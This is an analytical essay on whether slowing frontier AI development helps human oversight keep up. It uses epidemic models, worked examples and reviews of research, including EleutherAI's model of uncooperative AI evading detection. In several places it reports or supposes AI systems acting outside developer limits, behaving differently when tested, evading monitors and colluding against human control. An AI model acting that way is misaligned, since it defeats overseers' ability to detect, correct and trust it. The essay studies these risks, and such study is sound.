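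In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. (Decrypt covered this in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.) The figure measures how much Google depends on people, not whether they are keeping up. People could have more work even if the share fell. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week and 880 need a person. If AI triples the number of changes and the share drops to 50 per cent, 1,500 changes a week will need a person.

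### When AI does part of the checking

AI is already adding to oversight capacity. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That was over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code instead of going through volunteers.

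Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. If people do all the checking and repair, a tenfold rise in flaws means ten times as much work for them. If AI reliably does 80 per cent of the work, their workload still doubles. AI has to do 90 per cent to keep their workload at its old level.

Current models may be some way from that. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, discusses research that Hoodlet co-wrote on AI-written security patches, and the title gives the main result. Such patches can still save time if a person can quickly tell which ones work, but they save very little if checking takes as long as writing a patch. A bad patch that passes review is worse than none because people believe the flaw is gone. Stenberg finds that AI is very good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging which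 of them matter for security.

Newer models can also be harder to check. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British institute in December 2026, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves evaluators with less to examine. The institute also studies whether models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that could do this reliably might pass every test and still be dangerous. In either case the same hundred people achieve less, although staffing figures would not show it. During 2026, agents at several companies, including Anthropic, acted outside the limits their developers had set. Such cases take time to investigate, and evaluators then have to test for behaviour they might once have assumed would not occur.

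In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra raises the possibility that if powerful systems are misaligned in similar ways, they might work together against human control. Adding more AI checkers would then add little real oversight capacity. Narayanan expects defences to keep pace if people build them up gradually against weaker systems and use stronger AI as it arrives. Who is right depends on whether the checkers fail in the same situations as the systems they check. Shared failures are a manageable worry for software flaws, because a person or a program can often test whether a patch works. They are much more serious when checkers have to predict what a model would do in a situation nobody has tried.

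### Whether slow adoption already limits the load

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that the speed of capability progress is the main concern. Many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, and in their view both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. In a restatement of their thesis in their newsletter, Normal Tech, they conclude that policy should focus on deployment, even if AI begins to improve itself.

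Narayanan explained to Cotra in more detail what slows adoption. An AI agent that books travel has to learn from its failures, many of which occur only in real organisations doing real work. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers do not like being test subjects. Mistakes also matter more in some jobs than in others. A poor summary from an AI research tool wastes a few minutes, whereas a shopping agent can waste money. Narayanan expects AI to take decades to transform companies.

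If he is right, the oversight work that grows with use will build up slowly even without a deliberate slowdown, and overseers will have years to prepare. Slowing capabilities would then add little. Rules about where and how people may use AI would do more, because they act directly on the work that exceeds capacity.

Cotra objected that slow adoption by cautious customers may not delay the most dangerous uses of AI. AI companies could use their systems almost entirely for their own research, so the outside world would see little change until much more capable systems arrived. Nor will criminals hold back just because a regulator or a hospital is slow to adopt AI.

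The flood of software flaws supports part of her objection. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their first weeks with a model that the public could not buy. Slow adoption did not protect maintainers. Even those who had never adopted AI had to deal with the flaws, because the work came from what a few organisations could do with the model.

It is weaker evidence against Narayanan's larger view. He told Cotra that he would reconsider if more capable AI began to favour attackers over defenders, and in Project Glasswing defenders had the model first. He also said his views would change substantially if AI companies were found to be giving their own systems broad authority, for example over spending or running teams. Google's 88 per cent suggests that this had not happened in its coding by October 2026. But the recursive self-improvement Amodei described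 is the kind of internal use Cotra feared.

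## What a temporary slowdown achieves when no immunity builds up

A deliberate slowdown would give overseers less to do while it lasted. In an epidemic, immunity lets some of the relief for hospitals outlast the restrictions. AI progress produces no such immunity, so a better comparison may be a disease that people can catch repeatedly.

### A disease without immunity

People who recover from gonorrhoea can catch it again almost at once. Epidemiologists describe such diseases with the SIS model, in which people move from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. If I is the infected share of the population, everyone else is susceptible, and one equation is enough:

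dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

As in the SIR model, β is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. Infections level off when new infections and recoveries occur at the same rate, at I = 1 − 1/R0. The herd immunity threshold has the same formula, but here it gives the share of people infected at any moment, for as long as the disease circulates. With R0 = 2, that is half the population.

Suppose a government imposes the 60-day measure from the earlier example, which cuts the reproduction number from 2 to 0.7 for an infection that lasts a week. The infected share falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Six weeks after the measure ends, it is back at 47 per cent. The measure prevents about as many infections as the disease normally causes in ten weeks, and those infections do not occur later instead. But once the infected share returns to its earlier level, the disease causes as much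 illness as it would have without the measure.

AI progress resembles a disease that leaves no immunity, in that nothing stops it from returning to its old rate once the restriction ends. But an infection that is prevented never happens, while a generation of models that is postponed still gets built later, and somebody still has to check it. A slowdown therefore helps only to the extent that people handle the same progress better when it comes later.

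### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts, which is a reason to leave a dangerous condition quickly. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so it is not by itself a reason for either speed or delay.

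Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to the pacing of frontier AI. Capability F rises from 0 to 1, and the total danger H along the way is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral, state risk, multiplies h(F), the danger per month of having AI of capability F in the world, by t′(F), the months spent per unit of capability. The second, step risk, adds up k(F), the danger of each further advance. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the two integrals. Slower progress increases t′(F), which raises the first integral and leaves the second unchanged. If nobody learns anything from the extra time, a slowdown can therefore only make catastrophe more likely.

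In Gan's main scenario, the increase is small if the pause comes early. At full speed, AI goes in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A twelve-month pause at the start, with no useful research, raises that to just under 76 per cent, because the first systems are not very dangerous. (The 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.)

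With useful research, the same pause lowers the risk to 40 per cent. This figure is also an assumption, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict risk limits could lower the risk to about that level. Gan calculated that for a year's pause to do the same, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later risk, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The calculation implies that a short pause lowers total risk if a month of research removes more future danger than a month of waiting adds. People who agree about AI can still disagree about the danger of waiting. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. In the notes, Kenzi Amodei objects that we see no sign of alien civilisations, so perhaps something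 usually destroys them before they spread. A runaway AI would probably spread visibly too, which suggests that the destroyer is some other, earlier danger. This is a weak reason to hurry, since we may see no aliens because life rarely begins, and that step is behind us. Waiting still carries risk, however, and today's AI systems add to it through the agents already in use and the software flaws that nobody has repaired.

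Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a broader economic case against assuming that slower is safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that once a risky technology exists, further progress can reduce the danger, either by producing a technical solution or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In the 2024 version, they also argue that faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. However, that version is about speeding up all technology together. A slowdown confined to frontier AI would leave other fields free to advance, including some that make AI safer.

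Trammell and Aschenbrenner's treatment of step risk is more directly relevant to oversight. They write that running dangerous experiments sooner does not change the total risk from those experiments unless the risk per year is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation. Roughly, this means that doubling the number of experiments in a year more than doubles that year's risk.

Limited oversight capacity is a reason to expect danger per year to grow faster than the speed of development. Suppose people can check five advances a year, and only unchecked advances are dangerous. At ten advances a year, five go unchecked, and at twenty, fifteen do, so doubling the speed triples the danger per year. The faster path takes half as long, so its total danger is one and a half times as great. In this case, slowing down reduces step risk even though developers take the same steps.

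### One hundred units of progress

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a temporary slowdown can gain in this way. In this example, AI advances by 100 units and then levels off. Progress normally runs at 20 units a year, every unit needs checking, and people can check five a year. The slowdown covers the first two years, after which progress returns to its normal rate. The harm depends on how many units are still unchecked when the last one arrives.

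Without a slowdown, progress takes five years. People check 25 units, and 75 go unchecked.

If the slowdown limits arrivals to 5 units a year for two years, people check all 10 that arrive. The remaining 90 arrive over the next four and a half years, and people check 22.5 of them. That leaves 67.5 unchecked, a tenth fewer than with no slowdown. The third claim behind the hospital comparison, that the benefit lasts after the slowdown is lifted, is true here, but the benefit is modest.

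If the slowdown holds demand at 10 units a year for two years, demand is double capacity throughout, yet the number of unchecked units still falls to 70. That reduction is two-thirds as large as the one from the slowdown that brings demand under capacity.

The reason is simple. As long as demand is at or above capacity, the overseers are always busy, so

unchecked units = 100 − 5 × (years until the last unit arrives)

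Every year of delay gets five more units checked, whether the delay comes from a long, mild slowdown or a short, strict one.

The rule fails when progress is so slow that overseers run out of work. During a complete two-year halt at the start, they have nothing to check, and 75 units go unchecked afterwards, the same as with no halt. A later halt does better if overseers can work through a backlog. If the halt begins after eight months at full speed, ten units are waiting, enough to occupy the overseers for two years, and the final number of unchecked units drops to 65. Whether overseers can catch up this way depends on the work. Maintainers can repair an old software flaw during a pause, but a pre-release test done late cannot prevent what the model has already done.

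If there is no backlog to work on, the best speed for the two years is 5 units a year, because going faster adds to the overflow and going slower wastes the overseers' time. This resembles "filling the box", the policy of keeping hospitals exactly full, but without the immunity that eventually lets a government lift the restrictions. Later units need as much checking as earlier ones, so progress would have to stay at 5 a year for all twenty years to leave none unchecked.

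Growth in oversight capacity affects the outcome far more than the choice of speed does. Suppose capacity starts at 5 a year and doubles every two years, independently of the slowdown. The table assumes that people cannot work on a backlog.

| Progress in the first two years | Unchecked units if capacity stays at 5 | Unchecked units if capacity doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year (no slowdown) | 75 | 36.7 |
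| 10 a year | 70 | 16.7 |
| 5 a year | 67.5 | 11.1 |
| None | 75 | 11.1 |

Slowing to 5 units a year for two years now keeps 25.6 units from going unchecked, instead of 7.5. Capacity reaches 20 units a year after four years, and from then on people can check everything that arrives. By that time, 80 units would have arrived without the slowdown, but only 50 have arrived with it. The other 50 arrive later, when people have the capacity to check them. If people can also work on a backlog, they clear the remaining 11.1 unchecked units before progress ends.

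Even here, the slowdown can help without keeping demand under capacity. Demand of 10 a year exceeds capacity for the whole two years, but the slowdown still cuts the number of unchecked units by more than half.

These gains depend on capacity growing over time even when AI progress slows. If capacity grows only because AI gets better, a slowdown also slows its growth. Suppose capacity doubles with every 40 units of progress, which again takes two years at full speed. Slowing to 5 units a year for two years then leaves 29.4 units unchecked, compared with 36.7 without a slowdown. The reduction is only about seven units, similar to the reduction when capacity is fixed.

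### When one failure cannot be undone

A hospital that overflows can treat patients properly again once the surge passes, but some failures of AI oversight might leave no chance to recover. Suppose each unchecked unit independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe across n unchecked units is then 0.99 to the power n. With fixed capacity, this chance is about 47 per cent without a slowdown and 51 per cent with two years at 5 a year. With growing capacity, it is 69 per cent without the slowdown and 89 per cent with it.

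Irreversibility alone does not mean that a slowdown helps only if it keeps oversight demand under capacity. Each unit people check removes one chance of disaster, whether 70 others remain unchecked or none. But irreversibility does make the different safeguards more useful in combination. Checking 7.5 more units raises the chance of survival by about four percentage points when 75 would otherwise go unchecked, and by seven when only 11.1 would.

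Risk from other sources during the delay can cancel the benefit. With the same numbers and fixed capacity, each year of delay gets five more units checked, so it is worthwhile only if that year adds less than about 5 per cent of such risk. With growing capacity, the slowdown delays the end of progress by a year and a half and leaves 25.6 fewer units unchecked, so it would be worthwhile even if waiting added 15 per cent a year.

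Assuming that the units fail independently is generous, because AI systems often share training methods and data. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that all the units contain the same fatal flaw, which only a check would remove, and that one flawed unit is enough for a catastrophe. The risk is then 50 per cent whether 75 units go unchecked or just one. A slowdown that reduced the overflow without eliminating it would achieve nothing, so it would be literally true that a slowdown helps only if it keeps oversight demand under capacity. But even two years under capacity would achieve nothing if the overflow returned when the slowdown ended. Somebody would have to keep demand under capacity permanently or find the shared flaw, which would remove the danger from all the units at once.

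Checking may also miss things. If each checked unit still has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk over twenty years at 5 units a year is almost 10 per cent, even if every unit is checked. That is much lower than 53 per cent, but it means that staying under capacity is not sufficient for safety.

The units are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. A slowdown that covers only the first ten units would then give overseers extra time when they need it least, unless what they learn also applies to later systems.

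### When harm depends on the level of AI in use

Some harm may depend on how capable the AI in use is, and continue for as long as people use it. Counting unchecked units would miss this harm because it assumes that harm comes with each advance. A company could check every small improvement and still end up relying on systems that nobody can supervise.

Suppose people can safely manage AI up to level 30, in the same units as before. At full speed, AI passes that level after a year and a half. With a two-year slowdown to 5 units a year, AI passes it after three years. The slowdown postpones the harm by eighteen months, which is worth having and lowers the total over any fixed period, but once AI passes level 30, people face the same harm every year as they would have without the slowdown.

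*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model of such a world. The yearly risk of extinction rises towards an upper limit as the output of an AI-run economy grows (the paper also considers other forms of risk). If nobody ever reduces the yearly risk, extinction becomes almost certain in the long run at any speed of progress, so a temporary slowdown only gives people some extra years.

The result is quite different if the manageable level rises too. Let it start at 30 and rise by 10 a year:

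| | No slowdown | Two years at 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the manageable level | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| AI reaches level 100 and stops | Year 5 | Year 6.5 |
| Largest gap | 20 | 5 |
| People catch up | Year 7 | Year 7 |

The slowdown delays progress by only a year and a half, but it cuts the time in danger from four years to one. If harm is proportional to both the size of the gap and how long it lasts, harm falls by 94 per cent. A two-year halt would avoid the gap, because AI would reach level 100 just as people became able to manage it.

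Most of this benefit depends on the assumption that AI stops at level 100. If AI keeps advancing by 20 a year while the manageable level rises by 10, the slowdown delays the point where AI passes the manageable level from year 3 to year 6, and the gap then widens without end. At each AI level, people would still be 15 units better prepared than without the slowdown.

Level-dependent harm also makes it dangerous to pause at the wrong point. In Gan's scenario, the monthly risk from simply having the latest AI in use is about 250 times as high at the end of the full-speed period as at the start. A one-month pause at the end would carry a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe if research achieved nothing during it.

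### When falling behind destroys the means of catching up

So far, a small overflow has usually been better than a large one, but this could change if overflow destroyed capacity. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes how that might happen. People increasingly need AI to help them oversee AI, which works as long as they can catch and correct systems that do not cooperate. If people fall behind, more uncooperative systems escape correction and help to build the next generation, which is even harder to oversee. People then lose the tools they were relying on to catch up. Hospitals also lose capacity when nurses catch the virus, but the problem is milder because the nurses usually recover.

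This is the best argument for the claim that a slowdown must keep oversight demand under capacity. Almost all of a slowdown's benefit might depend on whether it prevents the spiral from starting.

Suppose the hundred-unit model has a point of no return, so that capacity disappears for good once 20 unchecked units have accumulated. If capacity would otherwise double every two years, full speed leads to collapse after about 18 months. Slowing to 5 units a year for two years prevents the collapse, because the backlog of unchecked units peaks at 11.1. Slowing to 10 units a year for two years also prevents it, with a peak of 16.7, even though demand exceeds capacity during the slowdown. A slowdown can therefore work without keeping demand under capacity, as long as the backlog stays below the point of no return.

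If the point of no return were 15 units, only the stricter slowdown would work. If it were a single unit, any overflow would cause collapse, and the claim would be true by definition. If capacity stayed at 5 a year, both slowdowns would fail after they were lifted, even with the point of no return at 20 units. The milder one would delay collapse until two years and eight months after the start, and the stricter one until three years and four months.

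Whether anything like this point exists is an empirical question, and EleutherAI built a quantitative model to study it. The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative part. If q is the uncooperative share, it changes according to

q′ = r(Fᵤ/F − q)

Fᵤ/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour, and r is the speed at which new systems replace old ones. The share therefore moves towards whatever developers are currently producing. New uncooperative labour comes from two sources:

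Fᵤ = (1 − O)(L + kq)

L is leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that people and well-behaved AI produce by accident. The term kq is existing uncooperative labour reproducing itself. O is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to detect and fix. The model represents the spiral through O, which falls when uncooperative systems get better at evading detection.

From published tests, EleutherAI estimated that developers currently observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 per cent of cases. It guessed that they catch about half of it, so the uncooperative share starts at 5 per cent. EleutherAI treats 10 per cent as the threshold for high risk. On its central estimates, the share passes that threshold when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI development as people do, and eventually settles near 25 per cent. When the researchers varied the uncertain numbers, the share ended below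 10 per cent in 35 per cent of the runs.

This forecast is worrying, but the uncooperative share rises smoothly, with no sudden change when AI overtakes human labour. On the central estimates, the starting share does not affect where the system ends up, so it can recover from a bad start. For the same reason, a temporary measure that halved the uncooperative share would have no lasting effect, because the share would climb back towards 25 per cent afterwards. In this respect the model behaves like the disease without immunity, whose long-run level depends on the rates of transmission and recovery and not on its history.

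In the model, new AI labour, monitoring and methods of evasion all grow in proportion to the same overall pace, so slowing everything equally delays events without changing their path. A slowdown helps only if it slows oversight less than AI development. Roughly tripling monitoring effort relative to AI development would keep the uncooperative share below 10 per cent, as would fixing known problems about six times as fast, but either change would have to last.

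EleutherAI also applied the model to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project in which developers lose control of an AI system unless they slow down. In the version where they do, AI progress slows to roughly a tenth of its former pace and, by EleutherAI's estimate, safety work increases tenfold. With diminishing returns, ten times the safety work might achieve about three times as much, and each stage of AI progress would take ten times as long. Together, these changes would improve oversight thirtyfold relative to AI progress, enough to hold the uncooperative share just above 10 per cent even with extremely high leakage. Most of the improvement comes from the slower pace, but only because safety work does not slow down along with AI progress.

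The model's smoothness is not strong evidence that the real world has no point of no return. EleutherAI lists several things the model leaves out, including uncooperative systems that fight the others and overseers who run out of capacity to deal with the problems they find, both of which could turn a gradual decline into a collapse. Even the model fails abruptly if leakage jumps suddenly. When the researchers let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate, the share of safe runs fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent. They suggest that a bad spell could do permanent damage that an equally good spell would not offset.

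Other uncertainties about the spiral point in the opposite direction. The spiral requires misbehaviour that passes itself on to later systems, and most misbehaviour today does not. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5 per cent. Developers also seem able to correct problems once they know about them. Across five of Anthropic's recent reports on its models, misbehaviour of known kinds halved about every four months, although this figure covers only what the company's tests can detect.

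The backlog of software flaws is a further reason to doubt that oversight collapses as soon as demand exceeds capacity. Reports have exceeded repairs since at least May 2026, and maintainers repaired more flaws over the following months. But this may not carry over to uncooperative AI, which, unlike a software flaw, could try to hide from the people overseeing it.

Anyone running a slowdown would find it hard to tell how much overflow was safe. In EleutherAI's model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, so a rise can be a warning sign. But a low reading can't establish that a run is safe, because for every safe run in the sample, there was an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe run's indefinitely. Even if some overflow is tolerable, a government that does not know where the point of no return lies has good reason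 to stay well away from it.

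## What could build up in place of immunity

In the hundred-unit example, a temporary slowdown helped far more when people's ability to check AI kept growing in the meantime. AI progress doesn't guarantee that growth, so people have to build for themselves the protection that immunity provides in an epidemic.

How much a slowdown helps build up protection depends on what that protection requires. Some kinds mainly take time, so a slowdown lets people build more of them before each new model arrives. Others require experience with more capable AI, which a slowdown also delays.

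### Alignment research as a vaccine

A vaccine makes people immune without making them ill. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, could protect people in a similar way. So could interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model. If researchers learned how to find and remove a dangerous tendency before release, that knowledge would outlast a slowdown. Developers would also have to use it, just as Hong Kong needed its oldest residents to take the vaccine it had bought.

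Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees time for alignment research as the main reason to hold AI back. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so he hopes AI systems will do much of the work, but they too would need enough time before each new generation arrived. Alignment research, the counterpart of vaccine research in the epidemic comparison, also requires capable models to study. Stopping all work on AI would therefore stop much of it, so Carlsmith wants restrictions that leave researchers with good models and enough computing power to run them.

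Researchers would then have more time with existing models but would wait longer to see later ones. In an essay for AI Impacts, Grace mentions the view that safety research works better alongside more advanced AI, and concludes that the argument could go either way.

The research would not have to be very productive to justify a delay. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent a year. The average person's risk of dying is about 0.75 per cent a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This assumes that the restrictions work perfectly and have no side effects. Gan's scenario implies a similar minimum benefit from research, since an early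 year-long pause without useful research raised the risk by just under one percentage point.

Carlsmith expects the first years of a slowdown to be the most valuable, because researchers will make the easiest discoveries first. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, think humans need to become more intelligent before trying to solve alignment. Carlsmith estimates that this would take more than a decade if it relied on changing biological brains, so a slowdown of a year or two would contribute little.

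The pace of alignment research is harder to judge. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* points out that safety often depends on context, which makes it harder to measure than an ability such as solving maths problems. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic has quickly reduced the kinds of misbehaviour it knows about, but newer models are harder to monitor, so developers may be detecting fewer problems even as they get better at fixing the ones they find. Nobody has yet shown whether safety methods are improving faster than capabilities.

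### Society's defences and the adaptation buffer

People can also make society harder to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the damage from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving them access to its files. The company can keep employees' contact details private, which makes the attack harder to attempt. It can train employees to recognise such emails, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. It can keep some false documents among the real ones, so a successful thief learns less. In the previous section's terms, adaptation raises the level of AI that people can safely manage.

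The time for this is limited because capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Carlsmith cites a broader estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in a little over two years, although the margin of error runs from about seventeen months to almost four years.

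In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues from this trend that governments cannot keep a dangerous capability from bad actors forever without increasingly invasive surveillance. They can, however, prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but the bad actors cannot yet do it. Against cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other infrastructure to rework their security, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

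Most of these measures take money and time, not more capable AI, so a slowdown can help, depending on whom it slows. Suppose a dangerous capability would appear in a leading company's model in January 2027 and in a freely available model in January 2029. If only the leading companies pause for a year beforehand, the capability appears in January 2028 but still becomes freely available in January 2029, which shortens the gap from two years to one. In practice, the pause would probably slow the others somewhat too, because they learn from the leaders. Defenders lose no preparation time if they foresee the capability and start preparing in 2027 anyway. This is why Toner recommends better forecasting as well as limited efforts to delay the spread.

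AI companies now deliberately create short buffers. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the US government had approved, and promised wider access within weeks, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In September 2026 it limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first to give them time to address vulnerabilities (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). A few weeks may be enough for a large company to repair its own most serious flaws, but not for open-source maintainers, whose backlog, months after Anthropic announced Mythos, was still in the thousands.

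Some defences do require more capable AI. According to the newspaper Aletihad (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said that using tools like Astra was the only way he could see for society to defend itself against a coming change in cyberattacks. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of AI that can fight back. If Altman and Nouri are right, a slowdown would delay some of the defenders' best tools. However, defenders mainly need better AI than their attackers have, and enough time to use it. A slowdown that applied to both sides would preserve that advantage. Altman was also explaining why his company had released a risky product, so he had a reason to stress its defensive value.

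Toner accepts that buffers may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone might find a way to make widely available models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

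### What people learn from gradual release

OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single leap. It initially withheld GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use, and now says this expectation led to that decision. Today the company expects a long series of gradually improving systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. If the company is right, keeping models away from users also slows down learning about those models.

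OpenAI's experience offers some support for this conclusion, though the company makes money by releasing models and so has an interest in it. OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later, it wrote that this had taught it far more about misuse than research alone would have, and that the misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case of this learning. During limited use inside the company, a model designed to work on its own for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines the whole course of the model's work, because individually acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. In a replay of a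 small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

Success on failures the company already knew about is weak evidence of success on unknown ones. But even without a public release, real use had exposed problems that testing missed. Gradual exposure can begin with a few employees watching for problems.

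That summer OpenAI also carried out a very small temporary slowdown. It paused some model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and later said it had developed Astra with stronger safeguards, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Public accounts do not show how much the pause contributed to those safeguards. The shock of the incident alone might have led to them.

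Economists have studied the value of waiting more formally. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call that discovery a disaster. If it happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming at all. As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more optimistic:

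dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster, including the chance of being stuck with a harmful technology. Because the risk μ falls over time, adoption should start in the least dangerous sectors and spread gradually to the others. Private companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the harm. The government can correct this with taxes on use, or improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

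Surprisingly, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, at least after an initial period, if the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster improvement increases the damage that people might be unable to undo, and it makes the benefits lost to a short delay smaller relative to the enormous future benefits. In their illustrative example, a disaster has an initial probability of 20 per cent and an average arrival time of 20 years. Adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

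These numbers offer little support for a short slowdown if people learn only by waiting to see whether something goes wrong. Two years without a disaster lower the probability from 20 per cent to only 18.4 per cent, and after 20 years it is still about 8 per cent. The model also describes slowing the use of a technology that keeps improving, whereas a frontier slowdown would slow the improvement itself.

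Its most debatable assumption is that learning takes the same time however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI.

A simple version of Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, that there is a 30 per cent chance it also does damage of 4 per period, and that one period of full use reveals whether it does. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, a loss of 0.2. In the second period, people stop using AI if it has proved harmful and gain 1 if it hasn't, for an expected gain of 0.7. Without discounting, trying AI therefore has an expected gain of 0.5 over the two periods, while waiting brings no gain and no information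 about the damage. If people cannot stop using AI once they have started, the second period brings another expected loss of 0.2, and trying it is a mistake.

Gans's assumption suits harms that depend on how people behave. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. The assumption suits an irreversible loss of control much less well, because the first clear evidence might come too late to act on. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course in which a regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. OpenAI's limited use of its long-running model was an informal trial of this kind.

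If developers take twice as long to produce each generation of AI models but still release it, people have twice as long to learn from using it before the next arrives. This weakens the objection that slowing AI development would reduce learning from use. A policy that slows public release while companies keep developing more capable systems in private would lose that benefit, because outsiders would have less experience of the models that matter most.

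### Institutions that outlast a slowdown

Bernardi and colleagues describe successful adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it worked. They call a society's ability to keep doing this its resilience. Institutions, which take a long time to build, provide much of that ability. Britain reduced pedestrian deaths partly through speed limits and safety campaigns, but societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

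A year's delay may be too short to create a mature regulator, but Grace argues that even short delays offer political opportunities. Public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020, and a more worried public might support a longer delay. Relations between governments also change. None of these changes is certain to help. The US testing centre, which has a small budget and no permanent leader, shows that institutions can stay weak while AI advances.

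A lasting institution can affect what happens when a slowdown ends. In the epidemic models, better public-health measures introduced during a lockdown could permanently lower R0. For AI, Carlsmith similarly prefers standing rules under which developers have to show that their systems are safe at each new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, followed by the old race. A domestic regulator could check developers' evidence without building AI itself, much as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them. Such rules would still protect people after a general slowdown ended, though they would also mean that the old conditions had not fully returned.

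An international version would be harder to build. Inspectors might need to study a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether its system was safe, and each government would fear that some inspectors worked for its rivals. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle to agreements between countries such as the United States and China, because a leak could help secret projects catch up.

### Whether old defences work on new models

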